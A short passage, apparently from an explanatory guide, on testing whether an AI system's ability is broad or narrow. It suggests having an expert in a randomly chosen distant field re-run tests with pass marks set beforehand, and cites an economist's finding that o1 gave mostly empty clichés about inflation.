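Finally, she can ask an expert in a distant field to set all three tests again there, with pass marks written down before they compare results. This helps show whether the system's ability is broad or narrow in areas where she can't tell a good answer from a fluent one. When an economist writing for Econlib asked o1, an older OpenAI model, about inflation, he found mostly "empty clichés" in an answer that might have impressed someone outside his field. She should choose the field at random, because a friend who already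 uses the system every day probably works in a field where it does well.
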